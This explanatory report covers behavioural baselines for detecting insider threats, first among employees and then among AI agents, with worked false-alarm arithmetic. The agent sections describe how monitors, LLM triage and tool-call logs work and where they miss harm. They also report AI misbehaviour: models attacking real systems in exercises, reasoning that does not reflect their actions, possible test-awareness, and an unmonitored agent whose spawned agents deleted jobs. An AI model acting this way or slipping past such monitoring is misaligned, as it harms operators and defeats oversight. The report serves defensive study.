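Over the past ten working days Elena downloaded 14, 16, 16, 18, 20, 20, 22, 24, 24 and 26 files. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the days typically lie from the mean, is 4. Today she downloads 34. Her standard score is the number of standard deviations between today's count and the mean:

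z = (x − mean) / standard deviation = (34 − 20) / 4 = 3.5

Elena's day is very unusual by her own history, but the software also compares her with a peer group, in this case the other accounts payable clerks. The quarter is closing and everyone is busy, so they averaged 30 downloads today, with a standard deviation of 8. Elena's score against them is (34 − 30) / 8 = 0.5. Conversely, a clerk who has always downloaded ten times as much as anyone else looks normal by personal history but very unusual next to colleagues.

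A score raises an alert when it exceeds a chosen threshold. If downloads followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 0.13% of ordinary days would score above 3. With 3 as the threshold, a company with 5,000 staff would get about seven false alarms a day from downloads alone. If it watched 100 unrelated features, 12.6% of staff, or about 630 people, would exceed the threshold on at least one of them each day. Overlap between real features lowers that figure, but real counts also have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, which raises it.

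The alert then goes to an analyst, who either finds a harmless explanation, such as a date in the accounting calendar, or passes the case to the hub.

### Combining many features

Software can avoid a hundred separate alarms by combining the features into one score. The simplest way is to square each feature's standard score (z) and add the results. Four features with z = 2 then give 16, the same total as one feature with z = 4, so several mild oddities can add up to an alert. But the sum treats the features as unrelated. Downloads and printing usually rise together, so a day with heavy downloading and no printing may be stranger than a day with a lot of both.

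An isolation forest takes such combinations into account. The program picks a feature at random, splits the data at a random value, and keeps splitting each part until every day is isolated. An unusual day is isolated after a few splits, while an ordinary day takes many because it is surrounded by similar ones. The program repeats this with many random sets of splits and averages the number of splits it took to isolate each day. It doesn't need examples of known insiders, which few companies have.

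Another approach uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each day's features into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the originals from them. Trained on ordinary days, it learns patterns such as the link between downloading and printing, so it is less accurate at rebuilding days that break those patterns. The difference between the original and rebuilt versions is called the reconstruction error, which *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) describes as a widely used measure of deviation.

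Feature design seems to affect detection more than the complexity of the model does. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reached this conclusion after reviewing 131 studies. All of these scores measure how unusual a day was, not how harmful it was.

### ELICIT and the 23 names a day

Maloof and Stephens built their system, ELICIT, to find people who use legitimate access to gather information outside their duties. Over 284 days they collected traffic that yielded 91 million events from more than 3,900 people on a working corporate network. They wrote 76 detectors, each for something an insider might do. One raised an alert when somebody printed to another floor, since an insider might do this to keep colleagues near the usual printer from noticing an inappropriate document. Staff sent about 95% of documents to a printer on their own floor. Five people in one department accounted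 for nearly all the jobs sent exactly four floors away, and the researchers could only guess why. A statistical model combined the alerts into a score between 0 and 1, using probabilities that three experts on insider cases helped set.

The recorded traffic contained no known thefts, so a red team, staff playing the attackers, carried some out. In one scenario a system administrator collected financial reports, and in another a disgruntled employee gathered proprietary documents before leaving. An intermediary removed the red team's events from the data and reinserted them one scenario at a time. The researchers knew which month to search but not whom to look for.

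With the threshold at 0.5, ELICIT flagged the insider on 16 of 19 active days, a detection rate of 84%. It also flagged an average of 23 harmless people a day out of 1,548, a false alarm rate of 1.5%. An auditor who picked 23 names at random would have had a 1.5% chance of including the insider, so ELICIT was about 56 times more likely to flag the insider than a random pick.

Most of the alerts were still false. The two test months had about 45 working days, so 23 false alarms a day would come to about 1,000, compared with 16 correct alerts. That is a precision of 1.5%, and the organisation had an implausibly high number of thefts. With a single insider active on three days, the same rates would give a precision of about 0.2%.

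The rankings look better than the threshold. The insider had the highest score in the organisation on 12 of the 19 days, and one of the two highest on 15. Analysts who reviewed only the top two people each day would have caught nearly as much with a small fraction of the work. But a company would have to choose its cut-off before seeing the results, which is harder.

The 19-day figure also comes from only six runs of the scenarios, by three people. ELICIT caught five of the six at some point. It missed an employee who took aviation software from an internal repository, because the researchers had written detectors for documents but not software. They excluded two other runs because a mistaken network setting sent the traffic around their sensors. A real company with that setting would have missed those thefts too, and if they are counted, ELICIT caught five of eight.

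Maloof and Stephens worried that ELICIT might just be flagging busy people, since every run it caught involved a lot of activity. They found almost no correlation between activity and score among the people above the threshold. This is only partly reassuring, because it excludes everyone below the threshold, and high activity may be what put the others above it. Administrative staff made up 10% of users but 39% of false alarms, so they were nearly six times as likely as other staff to be wrongly flagged. Their jobs involve a lot of activity across many departments, which several of the detectors looked for.

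### PRODIGAL and the top of the list

The US defence research agency DARPA later funded a larger effort, Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS). One of its projects, PRODIGAL, had recordings of the computer activity of about 5,500 people at an unnamed business. Commercial monitoring software on each workstation captured about 1,000 actions per person per day (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013, *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*).

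A red team led by Carnegie Mellon's insider-threat group invented thefts modelled on known cases and added the activity to the records of employees whose normal work fit the scenario. In September 2012 it inserted 13 insiders, active on a total of 98 person-days (a person-day is one employee's activity on one day), and in October it inserted six, active on 44. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspired over email and instant messages to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. The researchers trying to detect the insiders learned which activity had been inserted only after submitting their results.

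They computed more than 100 features and tried several ways of scaling them. The best was to express each day as a percentile of the same person's other days. A percentile depends only on order, so one extreme day doesn't distort the baseline as it would a mean. But Elena would get the same percentile for 34 downloads as for 3,400, since both exceed her count on every earlier day.

The main result is an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.979. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful person-day scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Senator and colleagues also counted how many harmful days appeared near the top of each ranking, where an analyst would start reading. The table compares a general anomaly detector with one designed to detect an ambitious employee recruiting others to steal.

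| Detector and month | Harmful person-days | AUC | In the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, September | 98 | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Designed pattern, September | 98 | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |
| General, October | 44 | 0.979 | 2 | 5 | 37 |
| Designed pattern, October | 44 | 0.789 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

In October the general detector had an almost perfect AUC, but an analyst reading its first 50 entries would have found two of the 44 harmful days. To find 37, the analyst would have had to read 5,000 entries in a month, more than 200 every working day, at a precision of 0.7%. AUC measures how well the detector ranks the whole list, including the tens of thousands of entries that nobody will read.

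The designed pattern had a much lower AUC because it ignored days that didn't fit its assumptions, but in September 43 of its 500 top-ranked days were harmful, a precision of 8.6%. It did well because the red team happened to choose a theft similar to the pattern. A detector based on web activity did slightly worse than guessing that month, with an AUC of 0.477, because the thefts involved little browsing.

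The researchers ran 484 experiments, but a company can't know in advance which detector will work best against its next thief. Later work addressed this by combining detectors. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* reports that over 16 months of data, a combination performed within five percent of the best individual detectors, which the researchers could identify only afterwards. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues also used a combination to find many kinds of theft that the developers had not anticipated.

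Judging employees by the month instead of the day gave analysts a shorter list. One method ranked all six October insiders among the top 228 employees. Finding all six would still have meant investigating 222 innocent people, and a company that did this every month would soon have investigated a large part of its workforce.

### A company that never existed

Few researchers can get recordings like these, because companies don't want to publish what their staff read and write. So the ADAMS program also commissioned an artificial dataset, which Glasser and Lindauer describe in *Bridging the Gap*. Their generator simulates 500 days of computer logs at a large organisation, with invented employees who have friends, interests, personalities and a level of job satisfaction. In one scenario, an employee becomes less satisfied after layoffs, starts arriving late, and eventually uploads documents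 to Dropbox.

Carnegie Mellon released the data under the name of its CERT division, and it became the standard benchmark. It is free and raises no privacy problems, and every harmful action is labelled, so researchers can compute detection and false alarm rates exactly.

Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge that they had no comparable real data, so they mostly guessed at plausible habits for the simulated employees, and that the logs came out cleaner than real ones. They give removable drives as an example. A researcher can use the data to check that a program finds the 0.1% of employees who use such drives most, but not to find out whether those employees are more likely to be thieves, because the generator's designers decided that when they wrote the scenarios.

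A detector's precision depends heavily on which version of the dataset is used. Version 4.2 has 1,000 employees, 70 of them insiders, while version 6.2 has 4,000 employees and five insiders. Suppose a detector catches 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else in both versions. By the precision formula used earlier for screening, 87% of the people it flags in version 4.2 would be insiders, compared with 10% in version 6.2. Jurišić and Tomičić found that nearly half of the 131 studies used version 4.2 and fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, and concluded that this preference has inflated reported performance.

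The review's advice to test on the harder version is sensible, but that version has only five insiders, too few to measure a detection rate precisely. A detector that catches four of them has a measured rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to more than 99%. The review also covers only studies of this one artificial dataset, so it can show that the benchmark is too easy but not how far scores would fall at a working company.

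*Chimera* (2025), a second simulation, used language models to play employees and produce richer logs. According to its project page, *Dataset and Source Code*, existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on the Carnegie Mellon data and 0.83 on the new data. (F1 combines precision and detection rate into one score, with a maximum of 1.) The near-perfect scores did not carry over to a different simulated company, and neither result shows how well the detectors would work at a real one.

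Other weaknesses make the published scores hard to interpret. *ADSAGE* (2020) points out that one of the highest reported AUCs, 0.99, relied on knowing whether an employee would later quit. Another system detected 86% of threats with a 20% false alarm rate, which would mean about 200,000 false alarms per million samples. The data also simulates an office of the early 2010s, and *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that it lacks Slack threads, project tickets and proposed code changes. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) calls the simulated data "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset" and uses it to test whether results generalise beyond simulation.

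Public recordings of real people exist, but they are limited. TWOS, which *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) uses, comes from 24 participants in a competition, and the Chimera researchers observe that its activity runs around the clock, unlike a normal working day. The neighbouring field of network intrusion detection has had the same trouble with benchmarks. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) repeated earlier experiments under stricter conditions and found a substantial gap between the near-perfect published results and what the methods could detect.

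### Ten audits a day at Google

Google has run a system called Facade on its own staff since 2018. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) argue that false alarms look rarer on the benchmark than they would be in a large organisation, because the benchmark's employees behave predictably. They are mainly concerned about the number of false alerts. A company that logs 10 million events a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them gets 10,000 false alerts daily.

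Facade scores each access separately instead of counting a person's activity. One neural network summarises the employee, using facts such as role, team, projects and meetings. A second summarises the document or database table, using the people who have opened it before. Training brings the two summaries close together for real accesses and pushes them apart for artificial pairings of employees and resources. The score is the distance between the summaries. An engineer who opens one chip design that only a distant team reads can therefore get a high score, even though a count of downloads would show nothing unusual.

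The system also discards a high-scoring event if several people with similar colleagues opened similar things at about the same time, since they probably shared a business reason. This assumes that it is much harder for an attacker to compromise several employees than one.

Kantchelian and colleagues inserted simulated attacks into data on real activity at Google. They report a false alarm rate below 0.01% per person per day for detecting attackers, and as low as 0.0003% for single events. With 100,000 employees, the first rate would produce fewer than ten false alarms a day, in line with their target of ten audits. At ELICIT's rate of 1.5%, Google would have had 1,500. Kantchelian and colleagues concede that such a strict threshold misses more attacks, but consider this necessary.

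Within weeks of its introduction, Facade also found several malicious events that nobody had suspected. That is better evidence than any simulated theft, although it doesn't give a detection rate, because we don't know what Facade missed. Google also did the evaluation itself, on a system built for an employer with an enormous amount of training data, so a smaller company buying a monitoring product shouldn't expect the same figures. PRODIGAL is no better guide to products, because the commercial software there only made the recordings, and the researchers supplied the detectors. A buyer would do well to ask a vendor for a trial like ELICIT's, with staged thefts in the company's own logs and a count of the harmless people flagged each day.

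### Thieves and researchers with the same task

In all these tests, the harmless cases were mostly people doing ordinary work. Analysts often face a harder comparison, between a thief and a colleague with a good reason to collect the same documents. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has tested this comparison.

Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness*, recruited 61 MITRE employees under the pretence of testing security software and randomly assigned each to a malicious or benign role. All were told to imagine they were short of money and to gather information on a given subject. In the malicious role, a new employer had offered them a better-paid job if they brought inside information about a sensitive contract. In the benign role, they were doing research for a prestigious internal team, which could lead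 to a promotion. Neither the participants nor the person running the sessions knew what the study was about. Each participant had ten hours over a week on a monitored laptop.

The malicious group ran more searches, kept whole documents and delivered most of what they found, an average of 375 megabytes. The benign group spent their time selecting and summarising, and delivered 69 megabytes. Malicious participants also split the work into more sessions and showed signs of trying to avoid the monitoring. Roles were assigned at random, so they probably caused these differences. But a few people who copied everything could have heavily influenced the averages, and participants did no ordinary work on the study laptops, so the study couldn't show how clearly the theft would have stood out from a normal week's activity.

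In a larger and more realistic experiment in 2021, 150 employees on a live corporate network searched for sensitive information, collected it and sent it out, according to MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024). One group did this for a government customer as part of their supposed job, another did it for a competitor, and a third, with deep expertise in computer security, also worked for the competitor. MITRE again found activities that distinguished malicious participants, but concluded that anomaly detection was "not helpful" for detecting insider risk.

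This seems to contradict ELICIT and PRODIGAL only because the studies made different comparisons. In MITRE's experiment, the benign participants were also doing something unusual, so a baseline would probably have flagged both groups. At a real company, few harmless employees send out many sensitive documents on any given day, so a baseline can help narrow thousands of people down to a few dozen. MITRE's result is more relevant to the next step, when an analyst must decide which of those few dozen is stealing. Knowing how unusual each person's day was is of little further use at that step.

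Later analyses in MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) cast doubt on two other popular indicators, odd working hours and the order of a person's actions. MITRE advises against using working hours unless the case is egregious. The researchers examined 5,957,005 sequences of activities and found 13 that looked potentially useful, but with so many candidates, a few could look useful by chance. MITRE recommends watching for combinations of particular risky activities, whatever their order, and concentrating on the searching and collecting that happen before information leaves the organisation.

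### When normal changes

People's work changes, so a baseline has to be updated, but an updated baseline adjusts to any gradual change, however large the total becomes. If Elena's downloads rise by one file a day, the mean of her previous ten days is always 5.5 files below her current count, and the standard deviation is about 3, so her standard score stays at 1.8. She would pass a threshold of 3 on the thirteenth day if she were measured against her original baseline, which had a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. A company can keep both baselines, but the older one will also flag everybody whose workload has grown for good reasons.

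Harm that began before monitoring is even harder to detect, because the software treats it as normal. Maloof and Stephens mention that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow over decades. A personal baseline started during that time could have included the spying.

A new role causes the opposite problem. If Elena moves to purchasing, nearly everything she opens will be new to her, and her old baseline will produce alerts until enough days of new activity replace it. A new hire on that team has no personal baseline. Comparing both of them with the purchasing team helps if the staff directory is up to date. Facade can score people who were absent from its training data because it uses facts about their role and team as well as their past behaviour.

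Some harmful conduct doesn't deviate from a person's normal behaviour. Maloof and Stephens open with Leandro Aragoncillo, an intelligence analyst arrested after allegedly searching for and downloading classified documents about the Philippines, a subject outside his assignments. If his job had been to cover the Philippines, the same searches would have looked normal. MITRE found that many of the ways its participants removed information broke no rule, and that many were visible in the logs but hard to tell from legitimate use. A careless insider who attaches the wrong spreadsheet to one email will also usually have behaved normally until then.

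Lowering the threshold catches more of these cases but gives analysts more alerts to read. At five minutes each, ELICIT's 23 names would take an analyst about two hours a day, and the 10,000 daily alerts in the Google example would occupy 104 analysts full-time. Maloof and Stephens argue that organisations guarding national secrets will tolerate many false alarms because a missed spy can do so much damage, and that their analysts could use the background information ELICIT displayed to clear innocent people quickly. This is convincing for 23 names, but Kantchelian and colleagues expect analysts who receive thousands of alerts to start ignoring them, a problem much like approval fatigue.

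The overall detection rate is the software's detection rate multiplied by the share of correct alerts that analysts recognise. Suppose a strict threshold flags 60% of insiders and leaves analysts enough time to recognise 90% of those, while a looser one flags 84% but produces so many alerts that they recognise only half. The company would find 54% of its insiders with the strict threshold and 42% with the looser one.

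## Behavioural baselines for agents

An employee's baseline describes one person, whose habits usually change slowly. An AI agent combines a model, instructions and a set of tools, and a company can replace any of them in an afternoon. The company has to decide what the baseline describes before it can call a day's activity unusual.

### Choosing what to compare

The software company with the coding agent has at least five options. It could keep a baseline for everything the model does in the company, for one version of the model, for one account, for one role (such as coding or customer support), or for one kind of task (such as tickets about wrong invoices). Each of these baselines fails after some ordinary change.

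| Baseline for | Ordinary change | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The support agent, which runs on the same model, gets a tool for issuing refunds | Refunds become normal for the model, so a coding agent that issues one doesn't stand out |
| The version | A new prompt tells the coding agent to run every test before submitting a change | The version is the same, but nearly every run is longer than before |
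| The account | The supplier replaces the model behind the agent | The account name is the same, so the software judges the new model by the old one's habits |
| The role | The company moves half its coding agents to a new model | The baseline mixes two sets of habits and fits neither |
| The task | A new search tool replaces a dozen separate file reads | Every invoice ticket contains a step that no earlier one had |

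Suppose the coding agent has averaged 20 tool calls per ticket, with a standard deviation of 4, and the company investigates any ticket that takes more than 32 calls, which is three standard deviations above the average. If the counts follow a bell curve, about seven of the 5,000 tickets that the agent's fifty copies close each day exceed the threshold. Then somebody asks for more testing in a new prompt, which raises the average to 36 calls. With the same spread, about 4,200 of the next day's tickets raise an alert.

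Comparing each copy with the other 49 would remove those alerts, just as comparing Elena with the other clerks explained her busy day. But it would also remove them if a model update had made all fifty copies careless with customer data. Comparing copies can reveal a problem in one of them, such as an instruction planted in a single ticket, but not a fault they all share. Using both comparisons helps an analyst decide where to look. When only one copy deviates, the most likely cause is something it read. The analyst should find out what the company or the supplier changed overnight if all fifty deviate on the same morning.

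An account is a particularly poor unit for a baseline when an engineer and an agent share it. Suppose the account shows 40 database queries on days when the engineer works alone and 2,000 on days when the agent also runs. Over ten days, half of each kind, the mean is 1,020 and the standard deviation about 1,033. If the engineer then runs 3,000 queries alone to copy the customer list, that day's count is only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.

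The company would do better to keep a separate baseline for each combination of model version, prompt, tools and role, and to start a new one when any of these changes. It would also do better to compare runs by task where it has enough of them. This leaves less data for each baseline. If the 5,000 daily tickets fall evenly into 25 kinds, each kind gets 200 runs a day, and collecting 1,000 takes a working week. The company can start collecting data before the switch by having the new version redo old tickets on a copy of the company's systems, although the model may behave differently there if it detects that the copy is a test.

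Behaviour can differ greatly between model versions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on simulations of a cybersecurity exercise in which its models had earlier attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The exercise asked for an attack, so these rates are weak evidence about office work, but a baseline built on one of these models would be a poor guide to another. A change of tools can matter as much. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview acknowledges that a new tool or scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) could bring out harmful behaviour that nobody had seen in ordinary use.

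Even a well-chosen baseline for single runs misses harm that builds up over many of them. Chu surveyed benchmarks and found none that tests for threats that develop across sessions. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, recounts that Anthropic had seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several only by looking at many requests over time. Partly for that reason, Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of data on its most capable models. The software company would need weekly totals, such as the number of customer records its coding agents read, as well as a score for each ticket.

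### What an action log records

Analysts who monitor staff piece together a person's day from traces left on several systems, and Maloof and Stephens had to work out who had left most of them. With an agent, a company can instead route tool calls through a gateway, a program that stores each call with its inputs, its result and its place in the run. The log can also include the ticket that started the run. Employers seldom have a written reason for an employee opening a particular file, but most agent runs begin with something close to one. An analyst can therefore check whether the agent's activity fits its assignment, which is more informative than checking whether it resembles last month's activity.

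Some systems also store the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before deciding on its next action. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring every internal run in full, including the reasoning. If an agent deletes a live table, the calls show the deletion, and the reasoning may show that the agent mistook the table for test data.

A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to its actions, because models don't always write down everything that affects what they do. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed Claude's attacks on real systems to a belief that the targets were part of a simulation, since Claude's reasoning repeatedly described them that way. After more tests, Anthropic wrote in September that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said. An analyst would be wise to treat an agent's reasoning like an employee's explanation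 and check it against the recorded actions.

Logs also miss any agent that nobody connected to them. ai.rud.is describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company did not log this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

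### Learning the usual order of tool calls

With a complete log, software can learn more than how many calls an agent makes. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TRACEAEGIS*, built a baseline from the order of the calls and the information passed between them. One of their two test agents works for a clinic. When a patient describes symptoms, the agent calls one tool to look up symptom keywords and another to analyse the description. It then calls the recommended departments' tools, which return checklists for the visit.

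A patient with a painful ankle and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may call them in either order. A program that memorised whole runs would have to learn each order separately. With 18 departments, there are 18 ways to call one and 18 × 17 = 306 ways to call two, so the program would need 324 patterns to cover runs that call one or two departments, and more for runs that call a third.

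TraceAegis avoids this problem by sorting the tools into levels. It goes through normal runs and puts each tool below the ones that must come before it. If two tools appear in both orders, they go on the same level. At the clinic, the keyword tool is on the top level, the analysis tool is below it, and all 18 departments share the level below that. TraceAegis then cuts each run into units that pass once through the levels. The run for the patient with the painful ankle becomes "keywords, analysis, orthopaedics" and "keywords, analysis, psychiatry". Eighteen such units cover every combination of departments.

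A language model then merges units into rules based on what they have in common. For example, knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain did in another, so the model writes the rule that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

To judge a new run, TraceAegis cuts it into units and checks its structure. If the agent called orthopaedics before looking up any symptoms, that unit has never occurred before, and TraceAegis flags the run. If the structure is familiar, a check of meaning follows. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department has a perfectly normal order of calls, but no rule connects those symptoms with that department. For a run P, the paper writes the requirement as:

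Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a run counts as normal only if both its structure and its meaning pass.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and on a purchasing agent at a car manufacturer, using 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar order of calls, and the other half had a familiar order with contents that didn't fit. They reported the results as F1 scores, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate:

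F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. A detector with 100% precision that catches only 10% of cases has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two would be 0.55.

TraceAegis scored 0.96 for the clinic and 0.93 for purchasing when the DeepSeek-V3 model applied the rules. (The paper's introduction swaps these figures, but the detailed results give them in this order.) Without TraceAegis, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.85 and 0.84 on the same runs. The choice of model matters a good deal, since TraceAegis with the smaller Gemma 3 scored only 0.81 and 0.74. Most of the benefit seems to come from cutting runs into units. Removing that step lowered the DeepSeek-V3 score for the clinic to 0.76, whereas removing the rules about meaning lowered it only to 0.91.

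In another test, on a working agent at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 staged deviations in the order of steps. This 94% detection rate does not show how many normal runs TraceAegis would flag there.

Both benchmark agents follow a set workflow, and their normal runs average about five and nine tool calls. A coding agent that reads, edits and tests in whatever order a fault requires will produce many more new but harmless units. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) also objects that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so a company with 25 kinds of ticket would have to prepare 25 sets.

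TraceAegis is also designed so that new runs can add relationships between tools to its baseline but can't remove old ones. If the clinic abolished a workflow because it leaked patients' details, a run that followed that workflow would still have a familiar structure until somebody rebuilt the baseline.

Bad habits can enter a baseline in the same way. *TraceDance* (2026) built benchmarks from real sessions of two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Leading models passed 67.9% of the cases that required a well-formed next tool call, but only 8.1% of those that required them to check something before proceeding. The cases target particular behaviours, so 8.1% isn't the rate at which agents make necessary checks in ordinary work. But if most of a company's past runs skipped a check, skipping it would be normal under the company's baseline, and a run that made the check might trigger an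 alert.

### From a high score to a thousand alerts

TraceAegis's scores would differ greatly in daily use, even if it worked as well as in the tests. The published precision, detection and accuracy figures are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. If so, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 caught 289 of the abnormal runs at the clinic and wrongly flagged 10 of the normal ones, a false alarm rate of 3.3%. The corresponding rate for purchasing is 7%.

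Suppose a large company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. At the clinic rates, TraceAegis would catch nine or ten of the harmful runs and wrongly flag about 3,300 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 97% to 0.3% and its F1 from 0.96 to 0.006, solely because the base rate of harmful runs is one in 10,000 at the company and was one in two in the test.

A better detector would still leave a lot of work. With a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the day's results would be:

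- real cases flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5;
- harmless runs flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000;
- precision: 9.5 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%.

About 1,000 alerts contain nine or ten real cases. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 84 hours, or a full day's work for more than ten analysts. The false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the alerts to be genuine.

A false alarm rate of 1% is a fair guess at what current monitors achieve. In Anthropic's April report, one monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it examined and another flagged 1%, and nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless. Those rates are for individual exchanges with the model, and a run can contain many. If each exchange had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of harmless runs with 20 exchanges would contain at least one. Flags probably cluster in the same runs, which would lower that figure.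 Even so, a buyer should ask whether a vendor's false alarm rate is per call, per exchange or per run. Some detectors are much worse. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites one, trained on 35,000 artificial runs, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

The result also depends on what the company counts as harmful. A base rate of ten in 100,000 might be reasonable for serious misconduct, but it could be much higher if the company also wants to find careless mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file. With 1,000 harmful runs a day, the same detector would flag 950 of them and 990 harmless ones, for a precision of 49%. This method may therefore suit agents better than employees, at least for finding carelessness.

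### What automated triage could change

Few companies will hire ten people to read alerts, but a company can have a language model read each alert first and forward only those that look serious. Anthropic does this for one of its monitors, and according to its April report, the automated second stage discards 95% of the flags. To test it, staff hid five transcripts of staged misconduct in a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four.

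Applying those two figures to the company with 100,000 runs a day gives the following:

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| After the detector | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After automated triage | 7.6 | 43 | 15% |

One analyst could read the remaining 50 alerts in about four hours. The company would miss another two harmful runs a day on average, which is probably better than having ten analysts who stop paying attention. But the estimate that triage keeps 80% of real cases is based on five transcripts, so the true figure could easily be 50% or 95%. Anthropic also regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real cases the new ones discard.

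Triage by a language model may not remove the detector's false alarms, as was assumed in the table. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), language models examined computer logs for attacks. Their explanations of real attacks were fairly accurate, but they also flagged many harmless events, and they reacted strongly to unusual names and high volumes of activity. A behavioural baseline flags much the same things, so a language model with these tendencies would confirm many of the baseline's false alarms.

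Triage can also discard alerts about real harm that it wasn't set up to catch. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. Anthropic's monitors flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. A company that wants alerts about careless deletions has to include them in the triage instructions and accept more alerts overall.

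People make the final decision on an alert, and they can dismiss a correct one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated monitor warnings about flawed training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

If running a language model on every log costs too much, a company can filter the logs with a cheaper method first. *TraceDance* searched 252,557 sessions, which would have cost too much to review in full with a language model or a person. Ordinary programs scanned the logs for patterns associated with the behaviour in question, and a small language model read only the matches. This method misses any case that doesn't match the patterns.

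### When an agent and a script behave alike

Everything so far assumes that the company knows which agents it has. An agent that an employee installed without permission has no baseline of its own, and its activity looks like the employee's. Such installations are probably common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global survey in which 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

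Such agents are hard to identify by their behaviour because other programs can behave the same way. A typical agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands on the computer between messages, but so does a program that installs software packages or an administrator's maintenance script. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they behave identically but one uses a language model and the other uses a different service.

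A program can be described by its behaviour, such as the commands it starts and the timing of its connections, and by its identity, such as its publisher and the name of the service it contacts. If an agent and a harmless script have the same behaviour, a detector that uses only behaviour must classify them the same way, so it either misses the agent or flags the script. More training data can't help, because the detector receives the same input in both cases.

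Canale and Soulis tested the argument on one Windows laptop, with 12 artificial agents, three pieces of AI software that were not agents, and nine ordinary workloads. Three of the ordinary workloads were twins, which ran the agents' scripts but connected to services such as a public index of software packages. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin. The researchers' own program, Agent Detector, flagged no twins and found all 12 agents in most of its five trials. It looks for programs that both run commands and connect to a known AI service, using a catalogue of 184 entries. Both conditions are necessary because an ordinary chat program also connects to a model but doesn't run commands.

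The test is too small to show how well Agent Detector would work across a company. The artificial agents were also unusually easy to find, because most of them kept their connections open constantly and the scans ran seconds after the agents started. Agent Detector normally scans once an hour, and only about one scan in three detected an agent that connected now and then. Canale and Soulis also corrected two of Agent Detector's rules after seeing earlier results from the same test.

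The argument about twins doesn't depend on those results, but exact twins may be rare outside a laboratory. Canale and Soulis accept that real agents might differ from real scripts in subtler ways, such as the rhythm in which a model's response arrives, and they didn't test a detector that uses such features. They argue for identity partly on practical grounds, because a computer can usually look up which service a program is connected to. This is easier than guessing from the timing, and easier to explain to the employee.

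After identifying a program as an agent, Agent Detector checks the organisation's list of approved tools to determine whether it should be there. The actions of agents that the company installed itself also need to be checked against what was approved. Suppose two runs of the coding agent each copy 300 customer records into a file. One run is for a ticket on which a manager approved the use of real records, and the other is for a ticket about the colour of a button. A baseline for tool calls would give both runs the same score. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know which agent acted, for which ticket and with whose approval.

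### What AI companies find in their own logs

AI companies were among the first to run agents on a large scale, and some now publish figures on how they review the agents' activity. Anthropic's April report gives the share of each kind of internal traffic that its monitors examine. The last column of the table shows the chance that the monitors examine at least one of ten exchanges, calculated from those shares on the assumption that they pick exchanges independently.

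| Internal traffic | Share examined | Chance of examining at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | 100% | 100% |
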